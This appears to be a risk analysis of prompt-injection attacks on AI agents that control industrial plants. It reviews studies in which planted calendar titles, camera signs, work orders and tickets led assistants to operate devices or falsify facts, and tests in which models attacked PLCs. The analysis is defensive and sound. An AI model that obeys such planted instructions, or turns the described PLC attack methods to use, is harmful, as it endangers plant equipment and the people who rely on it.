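The comparison is informal. The agent had no permission checks, and veganmosfet published successful examples but did not count the failed attempts. Laboratories have since replaced all the larger models with stronger ones. The result still matters to a plant that wants to keep its data on site, because the smallest model, which ran on the researcher's own computer, was also among the easiest to mislead. The gains that Joo and Kim measured in small local models do not show that such models resist planted text, so the plant would have to test for that separately.

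### Calendar invitations and real household devices

No equipment moved in either SCADA test, but in August 2025 *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reported attacks that operated real appliances in an apartment. The researchers targeted the consumer versions of Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. They put their instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title with the rest of the calendar. Later in the same conversation, it turned on the boiler, opened the windows or operated the lights.

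The attacker needed to know the victim's email address and get an invitation onto their calendar. Google lets users accept invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the email. The researchers assumed that most people keep the default setting, and noted that a former friend or colleague may count as a known sender. A plant has the same problem with contractors, who are known senders.

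Google had already divided the work among several agents, with one for the calendar and another for the home. Each kept its working context private, and only a central agent, the orchestrator, could start another agent. But the calendar agent passed the stranger's text to the orchestrator along with its answer, so the orchestrator received an outsider's words in a message from an agent it trusted. The electricity supplier's agent in the table has the same problem, which in this case was found in a commercial product.

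Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. The impact of an attack is its worst score across four categories, which are money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is an average of six scores, which cover the equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge and preparation the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. A grid then combines impact and likelihood into one rating.

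| Action | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Risk rating | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
| Operating the lights | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |

The windows were rated "critical" on privacy grounds, because someone could photograph the resident through them. On safety alone, they would have been rated one step lower, at "very high". The boiler scored low on safety because turning on a domestic boiler does little harm. These ratings don't cover industrial boilers, so a plant would have to redo the impact scores for its own equipment.

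The likelihood scores transfer better, but they are judgements of how easy an attack is, not measures of how often attempts succeed or forecasts of how often anyone will try. All three attacks are rated "very likely" because a computer science graduate with a laptop could prepare one in under a day. The lower ratings in the last column are also judgements, based on the researchers' estimates of how much harder a combination of five defences would make the attack. The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but the ratings they list put 10 of 14, or 71%, in that range.

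The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. In its full reply, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on the study's website, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products. Google extended user confirmations to risky operations, including device control, improved its handling of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to filter out planted instructions. It then reran the original attacks along with many variations and reported that the defences held. It gave no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how many variations it tried or whether any succeeded.

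### Text in a camera's view

Models that accept images can also read text in them, so anyone who can place a sign in front of a camera can send text to the model. Because a camera feed looks like sensor data, engineers may list it next to the tank level. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, measured the effect of such signs on robots.

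They tested four tasks with two models, GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. Two of the tasks, a drone making an emergency landing and a drone tracking a car, were simulated. A third used photographs from real driving. In the fourth, another vehicle blocked the path of a small real robot car, and the correct command was to stop.

| Robot car's model | Chose to drive on, no sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign beside it |
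|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The researchers scored these results on photographs taken from the robot's position, so the percentages count wrong commands, not collisions. GPT-4o's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the car might crash, then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. In the simulated landing, the drone flew the whole manoeuvre. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs with one. The best results on the other simulated and photographic tasks ranged from about 73% to 95.5%. For the drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1%, while the paper gives 72.8%.

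Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker never touches the robot or its software, but knows its task and system prompt and can test signs on the same model beforehand. At a pumping station, a contractor who installed the assistant might know all of this, while a passer-by would know none of it.

Burbano and colleagues are pessimistic about requiring proof that an instruction comes from an authorised person, because a self-driving car on a public street has to obey road workers it has no way of knowing in advance. They accept that this defence can work in a closed setting with a fixed list of trusted people, and a fenced pumping station is much closer to that. The utility can name everyone entitled to give the assistant orders, and none of them needs to do it by holding up a sign. If the camera is there to read a gauge, the assistant doesn't need any other words in the picture.

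### The record of real cases

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, using mock-ups, simulations or their own devices. Three searches on 6 December 2026 found no publicly documented case of an outsider hijacking an agent connected to a working plant. None of the searches looked specifically for cases in buildings or laboratories, so the result is weaker for those settings.

Criminals have started to attack agents in other fields. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with planted text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. An entry in a public incident database, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), adds that the attacks caused financial losses, but software generated that summary, so it is poor evidence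 that anyone lost money. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

Attackers have also used their own AI tools against control systems. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 of an active campaign against Siemens PLCs, in which attackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. In January 2026, intruders at a Mexican water utility used Claude to identify the control systems worth attacking. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, which relies on an investigation by the industrial security company Dragos, reports no evidence that they reached those systems. Removing a utility's own agent would not stop such attackers, because they can target utilities that have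 no agent.

Nobody has reported a hijacked plant agent, even though the first SCADA demonstration has been public since July 2025 and attackers are clearly interested in PLCs. This could mean that the risk is low. A plausible reason for the lack of reports is that attackers have easier options. Many controllers accept any well-formed command, and some are directly reachable from the internet. SANS, a security training institute, lists overexposed equipment and weak separation between networks among the weaknesses that still reliably let intruders in. Someone who can send a command straight to a pump doesn't need to manipulate an assistant into doing it. Criminals who want money also have more to gain from an agent that makes payments.

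The other reading is that there have been few agents to hijack and little chance of noticing if it happened. Nobody seems to have published a count of agents with write access to running equipment. The nearest figures come from a survey that Nozomi Networks co-sponsored and reported in *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). About 88% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI to secure their control systems, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function. The sponsors sell AI security tools, and these figures don't cover agents that run machinery. But if even security tools are rarely in wide use, agents that write setpoints are probably rarer. None of the 66 building studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reported sustained operation, which suggests the same.

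*SANS State of OT Security 2025* (Dragos, 2025) summarises a survey in which 10% of respondents reported full visibility at level 2, where the SCADA screens are, and about half had detection tools made for operational technology. Coverage was lower still among the PLCs at level 1, and was 17.5% at remote sites, which include most pumping stations. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that detection had become slower by the 2026 edition of the survey. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has an interest in these numbers. Its chief executive extends the case for monitoring to agents and other AI in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), arguing that adoption in industry is moving faster than security monitoring.

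Better network monitoring might not reveal a hijack, because neither the historian nor the SCADA log contains the work order that the assistant had just read. Unless the utility keeps the full text of each of the assistant's sessions, its investigators would probably attribute a changed setpoint to a mistake.

These two unknowns limit what an empty record can show. Suppose each agent is hijacked an average of *r* times a year, and someone recognises and publishes a fraction *d* of those hijacks. The chance of seeing no published case over *N* agent-years is then *e*^(−*rdN*). That chance falls below 5% only if *r* is greater than about 3/(*dN*), so an empty record can rule out only rates above that value.

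As an example with invented numbers, if 200 agents with write access ran for one year and one hijack in ten became public, the upper limit on the hijack rate would be 3/(0.1 × 200), or 15% a year. As many as 30 hijacks could then have occurred, and it would still be unsurprising to see no public reports. With 20,000 agents and half of all hijacks published, the limit would drop to 0.03% a year, and the lack of reports would be reassuring. Based on what is known about adoption and monitoring, the present situation is much closer to the first case.

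The formula also assumes a constant rate, but attackers change targets. They started attacking payment agents once this became worthwhile, and they could do the same with plant agents as these become common. The incident record may not give much warning, because reporting is voluntary. It is one of ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents that three US agencies published in October 2026, none of them mandatory (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

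The lack of recorded incidents is therefore fair evidence that hijacked plant agents are not yet a common cause of trouble, but very weak evidence that a particular connection is safe. The utility learns more from its own table, where the first row shows that anyone who has the duty inbox's address can send text to an assistant that controls the pump.

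## Estimating how often an agent gives way

For an attack to work, the attacker must get text in front of the assistant, and the assistant must act on it. Researchers report how often the assistant does so as an attack success rate. Published rates run from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the planted text, the defences and what the researchers counted as a success. A utility that wants an estimate for its own pumping station needs to know how researchers measured each rate.

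Four studies from 2026 come fairly close to plant work. They cover industrial paperwork, network operations, a robot's sensors and a nuclear control room, all of them simulated.

### Planted text in documents and tickets

An experiment at Purdue University closely resembles the case of the contractors' work orders at the pumping station. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five language models six kinds of industrial paperwork to process. One task was to turn sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. The others dealt with product data, chemical hazards, suppliers' quotes, quality inspections and customs forms. Text planted in the paperwork was meant to make the model do one of five things: override part of its instructions, leave information out, replace a true fact with a false one, break the required format, or reveal information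 it should have withheld.

Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. The success rate varied widely by model: 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It varied much less by type of paperwork, from 59.0% for customs forms to 70.4% for product data and quality inspections.

Attempts to falsify a fact succeeded most often in every task, with rates from 74% for suppliers' quotes to 97% for maintenance work orders. The Claude model gave way in at most 5% of trials with each of the other four aims, but in 45% when the aim was to falsify a fact. GPT-4o gave way every time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks more like ordinary work than a request to ignore instructions, which looks like an attack. The planted text still told the model to change something, so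 this is not pure data falsification, but a dishonest contractor could write something similar in a work order, since genuine notes often contain corrections.

The overall figure also combines two ways of delivering the text. Attempts succeeded 57.0% of the time when the researchers hid the text in the source document and 73.2% of the time when they added it to the end of the prompt. A contractor can normally only hide text in a document, so 57.0% is the more relevant average for the pumping station.

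Even that number is of little use for judging a model the utility might buy now. Four of the five models are more than two years old. The paper calls the fifth Claude 4.6 Sonnet when it describes the experiment and Claude Sonnet 5 when it gives the results. The discrepancy matters because Anthropic, which makes both, reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. The scoring is also crude. A program searched each output for telltale text, but the Claude model sometimes quoted the planted request in a warning while rejecting it. If the program counted such warnings as successful attacks, the model's true rate is lower than 10.7%.

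Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested agents that choose actions on a computer network. Each agent read a ticket, alert, log or similar text and then picked one of six mock tools, including one for changing the network's configuration. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose an unsafe action in 1.7% of 120 cases without planted text and in 82.5% of 240 cases with it. Crude attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time, and more plausible ones 97.5%.

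The researchers then added defences that rely on the model's own judgement. A warning in the prompt reduced the rate from 82.5% to 25.6%. Repeating the warning after the ticket brought it to 21.7%, and marking where the untrusted text began and ended brought it to 18.3%. The most effective of these defences was a second call to the same model, which judged the proposed action without seeing the ticket. This brought the average rate to 10.0%, but results again varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 chose no unsafe actions, while Qwen2.5 still chose them in 28.75% of cases.

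Controls outside the model did better. With the configuration tool removed, 5.0% of attacks still succeeded, all by exposing sensitive information, but all 30 legitimate changes were blocked too. A command gate, which is software that decides whether to release a command the model proposes, checked each change against a separate approval record. It allowed all 30 legitimate changes and none of the 240 attacks. This result was nearly inevitable because no attack had a valid approval and the attacker could not alter the record. It confirms that the gate applied its rules, but the gate's value in a real network would depend on how well the record is protected.

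Each scenario in *NetInjectBench* consists of a single decision, so the study doesn't cover text that an agent encounters partway through a longer task. It does provide figures relevant to the earlier doubt about small local models, since the three models tested are nearly as large as the smallest one used on the Korean air-handling plant.

### False readings and small samples

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) simulates a small wheeled robot whose language model decides where to drive. In the main test, the robot received three planted texts as if its camera had read them from a label. Dorzhiev ran each text 100 times on each of five models and counted an attack as successful when the robot drove to the attacker's destination.

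| Model | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (about 4 billion parameters) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (about 284 billion) | 99% | 93% | 61% |

A bigger model was no safer than a smaller one here. The table also shows that a narrow test can mislead. A buyer who tried only the first text would have concluded that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 were immune, although both obeyed the other two texts in every run.

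The number of runs also matters. After five runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash seemed to obey the third text every time, but after 100 runs the rate was 61% (95% confidence interval 51% to 71%). Chance can explain the difference, because an attack that works 61% of the time will succeed in five runs out of five about 8% of the time. In 15 of the failed attacks, the model didn't resist but answered too late to count, and without those runs the rate would be about 72%.

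Dorzhiev also fed false distance readings to DeepSeek V4 Flash, with no instruction attached. In all 90 runs, the robot turned or stopped for obstacles that did not exist. The model had no second source to check the readings against and did not question them. Stopping is a sensible response to a reported obstacle, so this result does not measure how gullible the model is.

To send false readings, the attacker needed access to the robot's internal messages, and Dorzhiev points out that the same access would let the attacker drive the motors directly. This may not be true in a plant. At the pumping station, someone who can interfere with the tank sensor's radio link may be able to affect the pump only through systems that rely on the sensor. These include the PLC loop as well as the assistant, so the assistant adds to this risk only where it can do something that the loop cannot.

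### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker send up to ten messages in a session, whereas in the studies so far the attacker plants a text and waits. Five agents, all using the same model, act as the operating crew of a nuclear plant in a simplified text simulation. The attacker can pose as an outsider, a member of staff or a supplier, or speak through a compromised agent. After each message, the attacker receives a short summary of its effect.

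Fixed rules set how much authority each action needed, and a simple program stood in for the human who approves important actions. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the reactor core. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so no one had to judge whether a reply sounded dangerous.

The researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of the sessions, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B in 11.4%, and Gemma 4 26B in 12.1%. These are small or mid-sized models, so the figures don't describe the strongest systems commercially available.

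Rates were much higher when the attacker wrote new messages in response to each model. GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of 574 sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had done best in the replay, lost one in 37.5%. Part of the gap between the replay and the fresh attacks comes from how the researchers chose the recorded sessions. They dropped any with fewer than three attacker messages, but almost all breaches happened within the first three turns, so the selection probably removed many of the most effective attacks. The replay is useful for comparing models on identical messages, but the fresh attacks are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

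The four models seldom failed in the same sessions. Fifty sessions caused at least one model to fail, but none caused all four to fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, and suggest that a panel of different models, each with a veto, could block many attacks.

Chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed independently at its own rate, at least one would fail in about 37% of sessions, compared with the observed 33.6%, and all four would be expected to fail in about 0.02 of the 149 sessions. Each model also faced each session only once and might have failed in different sessions on a second run. A panel of models could still help, because independent failures rarely coincide, but the researchers did not test one against an attacker looking for messages that work on every member.

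Their comparison of defences is more directly useful to a buyer. One defence was a set of ten optional guardrails, including checks on the sender's identity and a requirement to cite a procedure. In another, one of the five agents acted as a safety adviser and reviewed the others' decisions.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No optional guardrails, average of four set-ups | 27.1% | 36.4% |
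| All ten guardrails, average of four set-ups | 20.2% | 38.5% |
| All guardrails, plant running normally, no adviser | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| All guardrails, plant running normally, with adviser | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Adding the adviser almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini but coincided with more of them on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure in the last two rows comes from 72 sessions. The fall for GPT-5.4-mini is far too large to be chance, but with samples of that size, a rise of about 10 points like Claude Haiku's would occur by chance roughly one time in five. There is therefore good evidence that the adviser failed to help Claude Haiku, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

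This may be because the adviser was itself a language model, and in the session logs the Claude Haiku version approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4-mini version rejected. As for the guardrails, Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the checks were not designed to catch. If a supplier tells the utility that its guardrails cut attacks by some percentage, that figure applies to the model the supplier tested and may no longer hold after the next model upgrade.

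### What developers report about newer models

Developers' own tests cover more recent models, though mostly on office and programming work. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares eleven models with downloadable weights, all running in the same agent software. The company planted the same message in emails, files and other content that the agent read during ordinary tasks. It made 949 attempts per model in one set of tasks and 560 in another, then repeated them with a short policy in the prompt telling the agent not to take instructions from such content. The table shows results for five of the models.

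| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The models that a plant can run on its own computers therefore range from ones that resist this message almost completely to ones that obey it nearly half the time. The best results are far better than those of the small models in *NetInjectBench*. A model can also score low because it gets little done, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed the message in only 1.2% of attempts in the first set, but it completed few tasks even without an attack.

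Reflection AI warns that these figures do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. A test with fixed attacks understates how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because the attacker can change the text after every failure.

The company also had Gray Swan, a security firm, test Beam with an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The prompt-injection part of this test used 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants. Gray Swan measured both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Individual injection attempts on Beam seldom succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might do better.

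Anthropic's recent models have improved on tests of this kind. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported the best result then seen on an external prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

Digital Applied (2026), a digital services company, reports in its summary of the June system card that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. This fivefold improvement is substantial, but its value to a plant depends on how many times an attacker can try. Anthropic has since introduced newer versions, most recently in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

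### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attacker makes *n* attempts that do not affect one another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the result is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

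| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *n*. If a new model is ten times harder to mislead, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. If the 0.41% in Anthropic's coding test is a rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. At the older model's 2.09%, the figure would be more than 98%.

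An agent that resists every attempt in a test may still give way sometimes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted all 949 attempts in the first set of tasks. By the same reasoning as for the empty incident record, its true rate of giving way could be as high as 3/949, or about 0.3%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 27% chance of at least one success. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack in the test.

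The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts with the same text against the same model tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, one text in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is then 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who sends each of the 100 texts once is certain to succeed.

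In experiments with a robot, Dorzhiev put a filter in front of the robot's model and tested 19 disguised texts against it, 30 times each. The attack succeeded in 58 of the 570 runs, or 10.2%, and all 58 successes came from two of the texts.

| Attacker's method | Formula, with *p* = 10.2% | Chance implied by the test results |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one text at random and send it 30 times | 96% | about 11% |
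| Send each of the 19 texts once | 87% | nearly 100% |

The formula's answer is therefore too high if an attacker keeps repeating one text, and too low if the attacker varies it. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed can also improve the next one, which further raises the chance of success. The formula is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the danger from a persistent attacker who varies the text and learns from the results.

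An outsider who writes to the pumping station may never see how the assistant responds, which limits what they can learn from each attempt. But if the utility uses a model that anyone can download or rent, the attacker can practise on another copy. This practice will be imperfect unless the attacker knows the assistant's prompt and tools. The attacker might fail thousands of times in private and send the utility only the one message that worked. A count of suspicious messages in the utility's logs would then greatly understate *n*, the number of attempts.

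The utility cannot control that practice, but it can limit what a planted text can trigger and how many texts outsiders can submit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest contractor files 20 work orders a year and that each has a 0.1% chance of misleading the assistant. The formula gives a 2% chance of at least one success in a year. Someone who sends 1,000 emails to the duty inbox at the same success rate has a 63% chance. A model ten times more resistant would reduce the email risk to 9.5%, while an assistant that does not read the inbox would avoid it.

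## Estimating what a wrong command could damage

When a message misleads the assistant, the immediate result is only a command, which may not cause physical harm. At the pumping station, a wrong speed setpoint might make the tank overflow, or an operator might notice it and change it back. In past attacks on control systems, attackers have often gained control of equipment but done little damage with it.

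### From Stuxnet to the Polish energy attack

| Incident | Route in | What the attackers did | Harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | Malware on removable drives, probably through contractors | Changed the speed of uranium centrifuges and showed operators normal readings | About 1,000 broken centrifuges, by an outside estimate | Staff replaced the machines and enrichment continued |
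| Ukraine, 2015 | Phishing emails, then stolen remote-access passwords | Opened circuit breakers from the operators' own software | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Staff closed the breakers by hand |
| Ukraine, 2016 | An earlier intrusion into the grid company's network | Sent valid commands to open breakers | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Manual switching; malware aimed at protective relays failed |
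| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Office network, then the safety system's engineering computer | Loaded new code into the safety controllers | Plant shutdowns, no injuries | The controllers detected a mismatch and shut the plant down |
| Oldsmar, Florida, 2021 (disputed) | Remote-access software, by the first account | Raised a chemical dose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million | None | An operator reversed it at once |
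| Unitronics controllers, several countries, 2023 | Internet-exposed PLCs with default passwords | Defaced screens and replaced some control programs | About 180 Irish homes without water for two days | Utilities ran equipment by hand |
| FrostyGoop, Ukraine, 2024 | Probably an internet-facing service | Sent valid commands and falsified temperature readings | Heating failure in freezing weather | Staff repaired the system in almost two days |
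| Norwegian dam, 2025 | A web control panel with a weak password | Opened a water valve fully | None, though about 500 extra litres a second flowed for four hours | The river could carry far more |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Exposed remote-access gateways and default passwords | Disabled the devices used for remote control | At least 30 sites lost contact with grid operators | Generation did not depend on those devices |
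| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | A wind farm, then a private mobile network | Stopped PLCs and locked them with a password | A turbine and the water treatment system shut down | Operators reloaded the control programs |

In these incidents, people sent the commands themselves or wrote malware that sent them. None involved a hijacked agent, and most of the attacks took place before any plant had an agent.

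In 2021, the local sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the dose of sodium hydroxide at Oldsmar's water plant while an operator watched the cursor move. Two years later, the former city manager called it a probable employee error, and the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The case is still useful for estimating damage because the setpoint change would have had the same effect whoever made it. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes and would have passed further checks on the way.

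The FrostyGoop attack did more harm because heating customers had no such margin. Dragos reports that the heating company in Lviv supplied over 600 apartment buildings, and that residents endured sub-zero temperatures while staff repaired the system. The affected district has around 100,000 residents, according to The Record. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked monitoring, so the operators could not see what was happening.

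The best-documented case is the Polish attacks of 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber incident team, covers the wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. At the plant, the attackers tried to erase data across the company's computers, but security software blocked them. At the farms, they had enough access to interrupt generation, but even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

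The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened there. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers crossed from the wind farm to a PLC that still had its default password, then explored the plant's network for a week. After the attackers stopped the turbine, the operators reset the PLCs and reloaded the control programs from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company at first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance that day.

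Attacks on water utilities in the summer of 2026 also had mixed results, so the number of systems attacked is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Vicens (2026) reported in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* that attackers had targeted more than 30 Minnesota water systems in two days, while the state's IT agency knew of no active requests for residents to change their water use. An official quoted in AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) said that nine Michigan systems were also attacked and all kept operating safely. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that other utilities had to run their equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water.

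### Valid credentials and valid commands

Stuxnet and Triton required malware written for particular controllers. Most of the other attacks used valid passwords and commands the equipment was designed to accept. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers opened breakers with the software that operators used every day. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes the commands sent to the heating controllers as legitimate Modbus commands.

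An agent with write access already has the working login and valid commands that these attackers needed. It also has information that outsiders spend time gathering. The attackers in Poland first scanned the private mobile network on 18 December and stopped the turbine 11 days later. An assistant at the pumping station would have the name of the tag that sets the pump's speed from its first day.

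In other ways, an outsider who steers an agent has less power than one who logs in. The Polish attackers could put a PLC into stop mode and change its password, but an agent whose only write tool changes a speed setpoint can do neither, even when misled. An outsider who plants text in a work order may also never learn whether the pump responded, whereas the Polish attackers opened the SCADA system's web page at the end, probably to check their results.

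In most of these cases, the equipment and its surroundings limited the harm, whether or not anyone recognised an attack. The Norwegian river had room for the extra water, and the Polish wind turbines could run without remote control. In the other cases, staff had another way to operate the equipment. The utility can look for similar conditions at its pumping station. If the tank overflows into a storm drain, for example, a wrong pump speed may waste water without flooding anything.

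### Tests of models as attackers

Two sets of tests from 2026 measured how well language models can use access to a controller to cause a physical effect. In both, researchers gave the model a harmful goal, so the results apply to an AI run by an attacker rather than a plant's own agent that someone has misled.

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected real PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to simulated processes. Five models each had 100 actions and up to an hour per run to push a process into a harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. The researchers gave the models the PLC's network address and the goal, but not the communication protocol or which stored values controlled the process. They scored each run by applying fixed rules to independent records, not to the model's own account of its progress.

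| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read a value | 142 |
| Wrote a value | 141 |
| Wrote a value that the process used | 137 |
| Held a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Of all runs, 31.3% succeeded. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79%), about half of all the successes. Gemini 3.5 Flash was next with 15 of 48, and the other three models each succeeded in 5 to 9. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so 79% is probably too low an estimate for the best model an attacker could use today.

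The models failed most often at learning to communicate with the PLC. Once they could read a value, they could almost always write one. An approved agent doesn't have to learn to communicate with the PLC, because its MCP server handles the protocol. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models one shared protocol on software controllers, all 60 runs wrote a relevant value and 30 maintained the harmful state.

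In 62 of the 137 runs on real PLCs, the model wrote a relevant value but did not cause sustained harm. The control program might overwrite the value, or the process might drift back before 30 seconds had passed. In matched sets of 90 runs, the share of relevant writes that led to sustained harm rose from 44.2% to 64.0% when the models could see more of the process. An agent that advises operators needs this information about the process, so the researchers recommend keeping detailed monitoring separate from permission to write.

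Their results also show that a protective limit can be set too high to prevent harm. In the simulated tank, the harmful state began at 85% full, but the program did not force the level down until 90%. Of 34 runs with a relevant write, 25 held the level above 85%. In the simulated heater, the harmful state began at 130°C, but the trip was set at 135°C, and 20 of 36 runs held the temperature above 130°C. Plant operators who rely on such a limit need to compare it with the point where harm starts.

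These figures do not measure the chance that a hijacked agent would cause damage. The models in *PLCBench* had an hour to pursue one harmful goal, while planted text might produce a single wrong write before the agent returns to its task. The simulated plants also had no operators to intervene, and the researchers did not study damage to equipment or test defences. Even a single setpoint change may last, though, because the PLC will hold the new target.

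The other tests involved a larger network and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory plant that the US consultancy Booz Allen built with hundreds of office and industrial devices. Models achieved all eight attack goals, including control of the arm. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone. The test rules required human approval before any physical action.

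Firewalls and other security tools slowed the models but did not stop them permanently. Simple equipment settings also had some effect. One controller initially refused a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The account comes from Booz Allen, which sells security services. It gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it shows what the models could do but not how reliably.

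One finding was that a single SCADA gateway had live, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so control of the gateway gave access to all of them. An MCP server that connects an AI assistant to every pump in a district would concentrate access in the same way.

### Exposed devices and weak passwords

A plant manager could reasonably object that prompt injection is the wrong thing to worry about. Attackers reached the Unitronics controllers, the Norwegian dam and the Polish wind farms through exposed equipment or weak passwords, and nobody has reported an attacker hijacking a plant's agent. A utility with limited money should therefore take its PLCs off the internet before it studies whether comments in its work orders could carry injected prompts.

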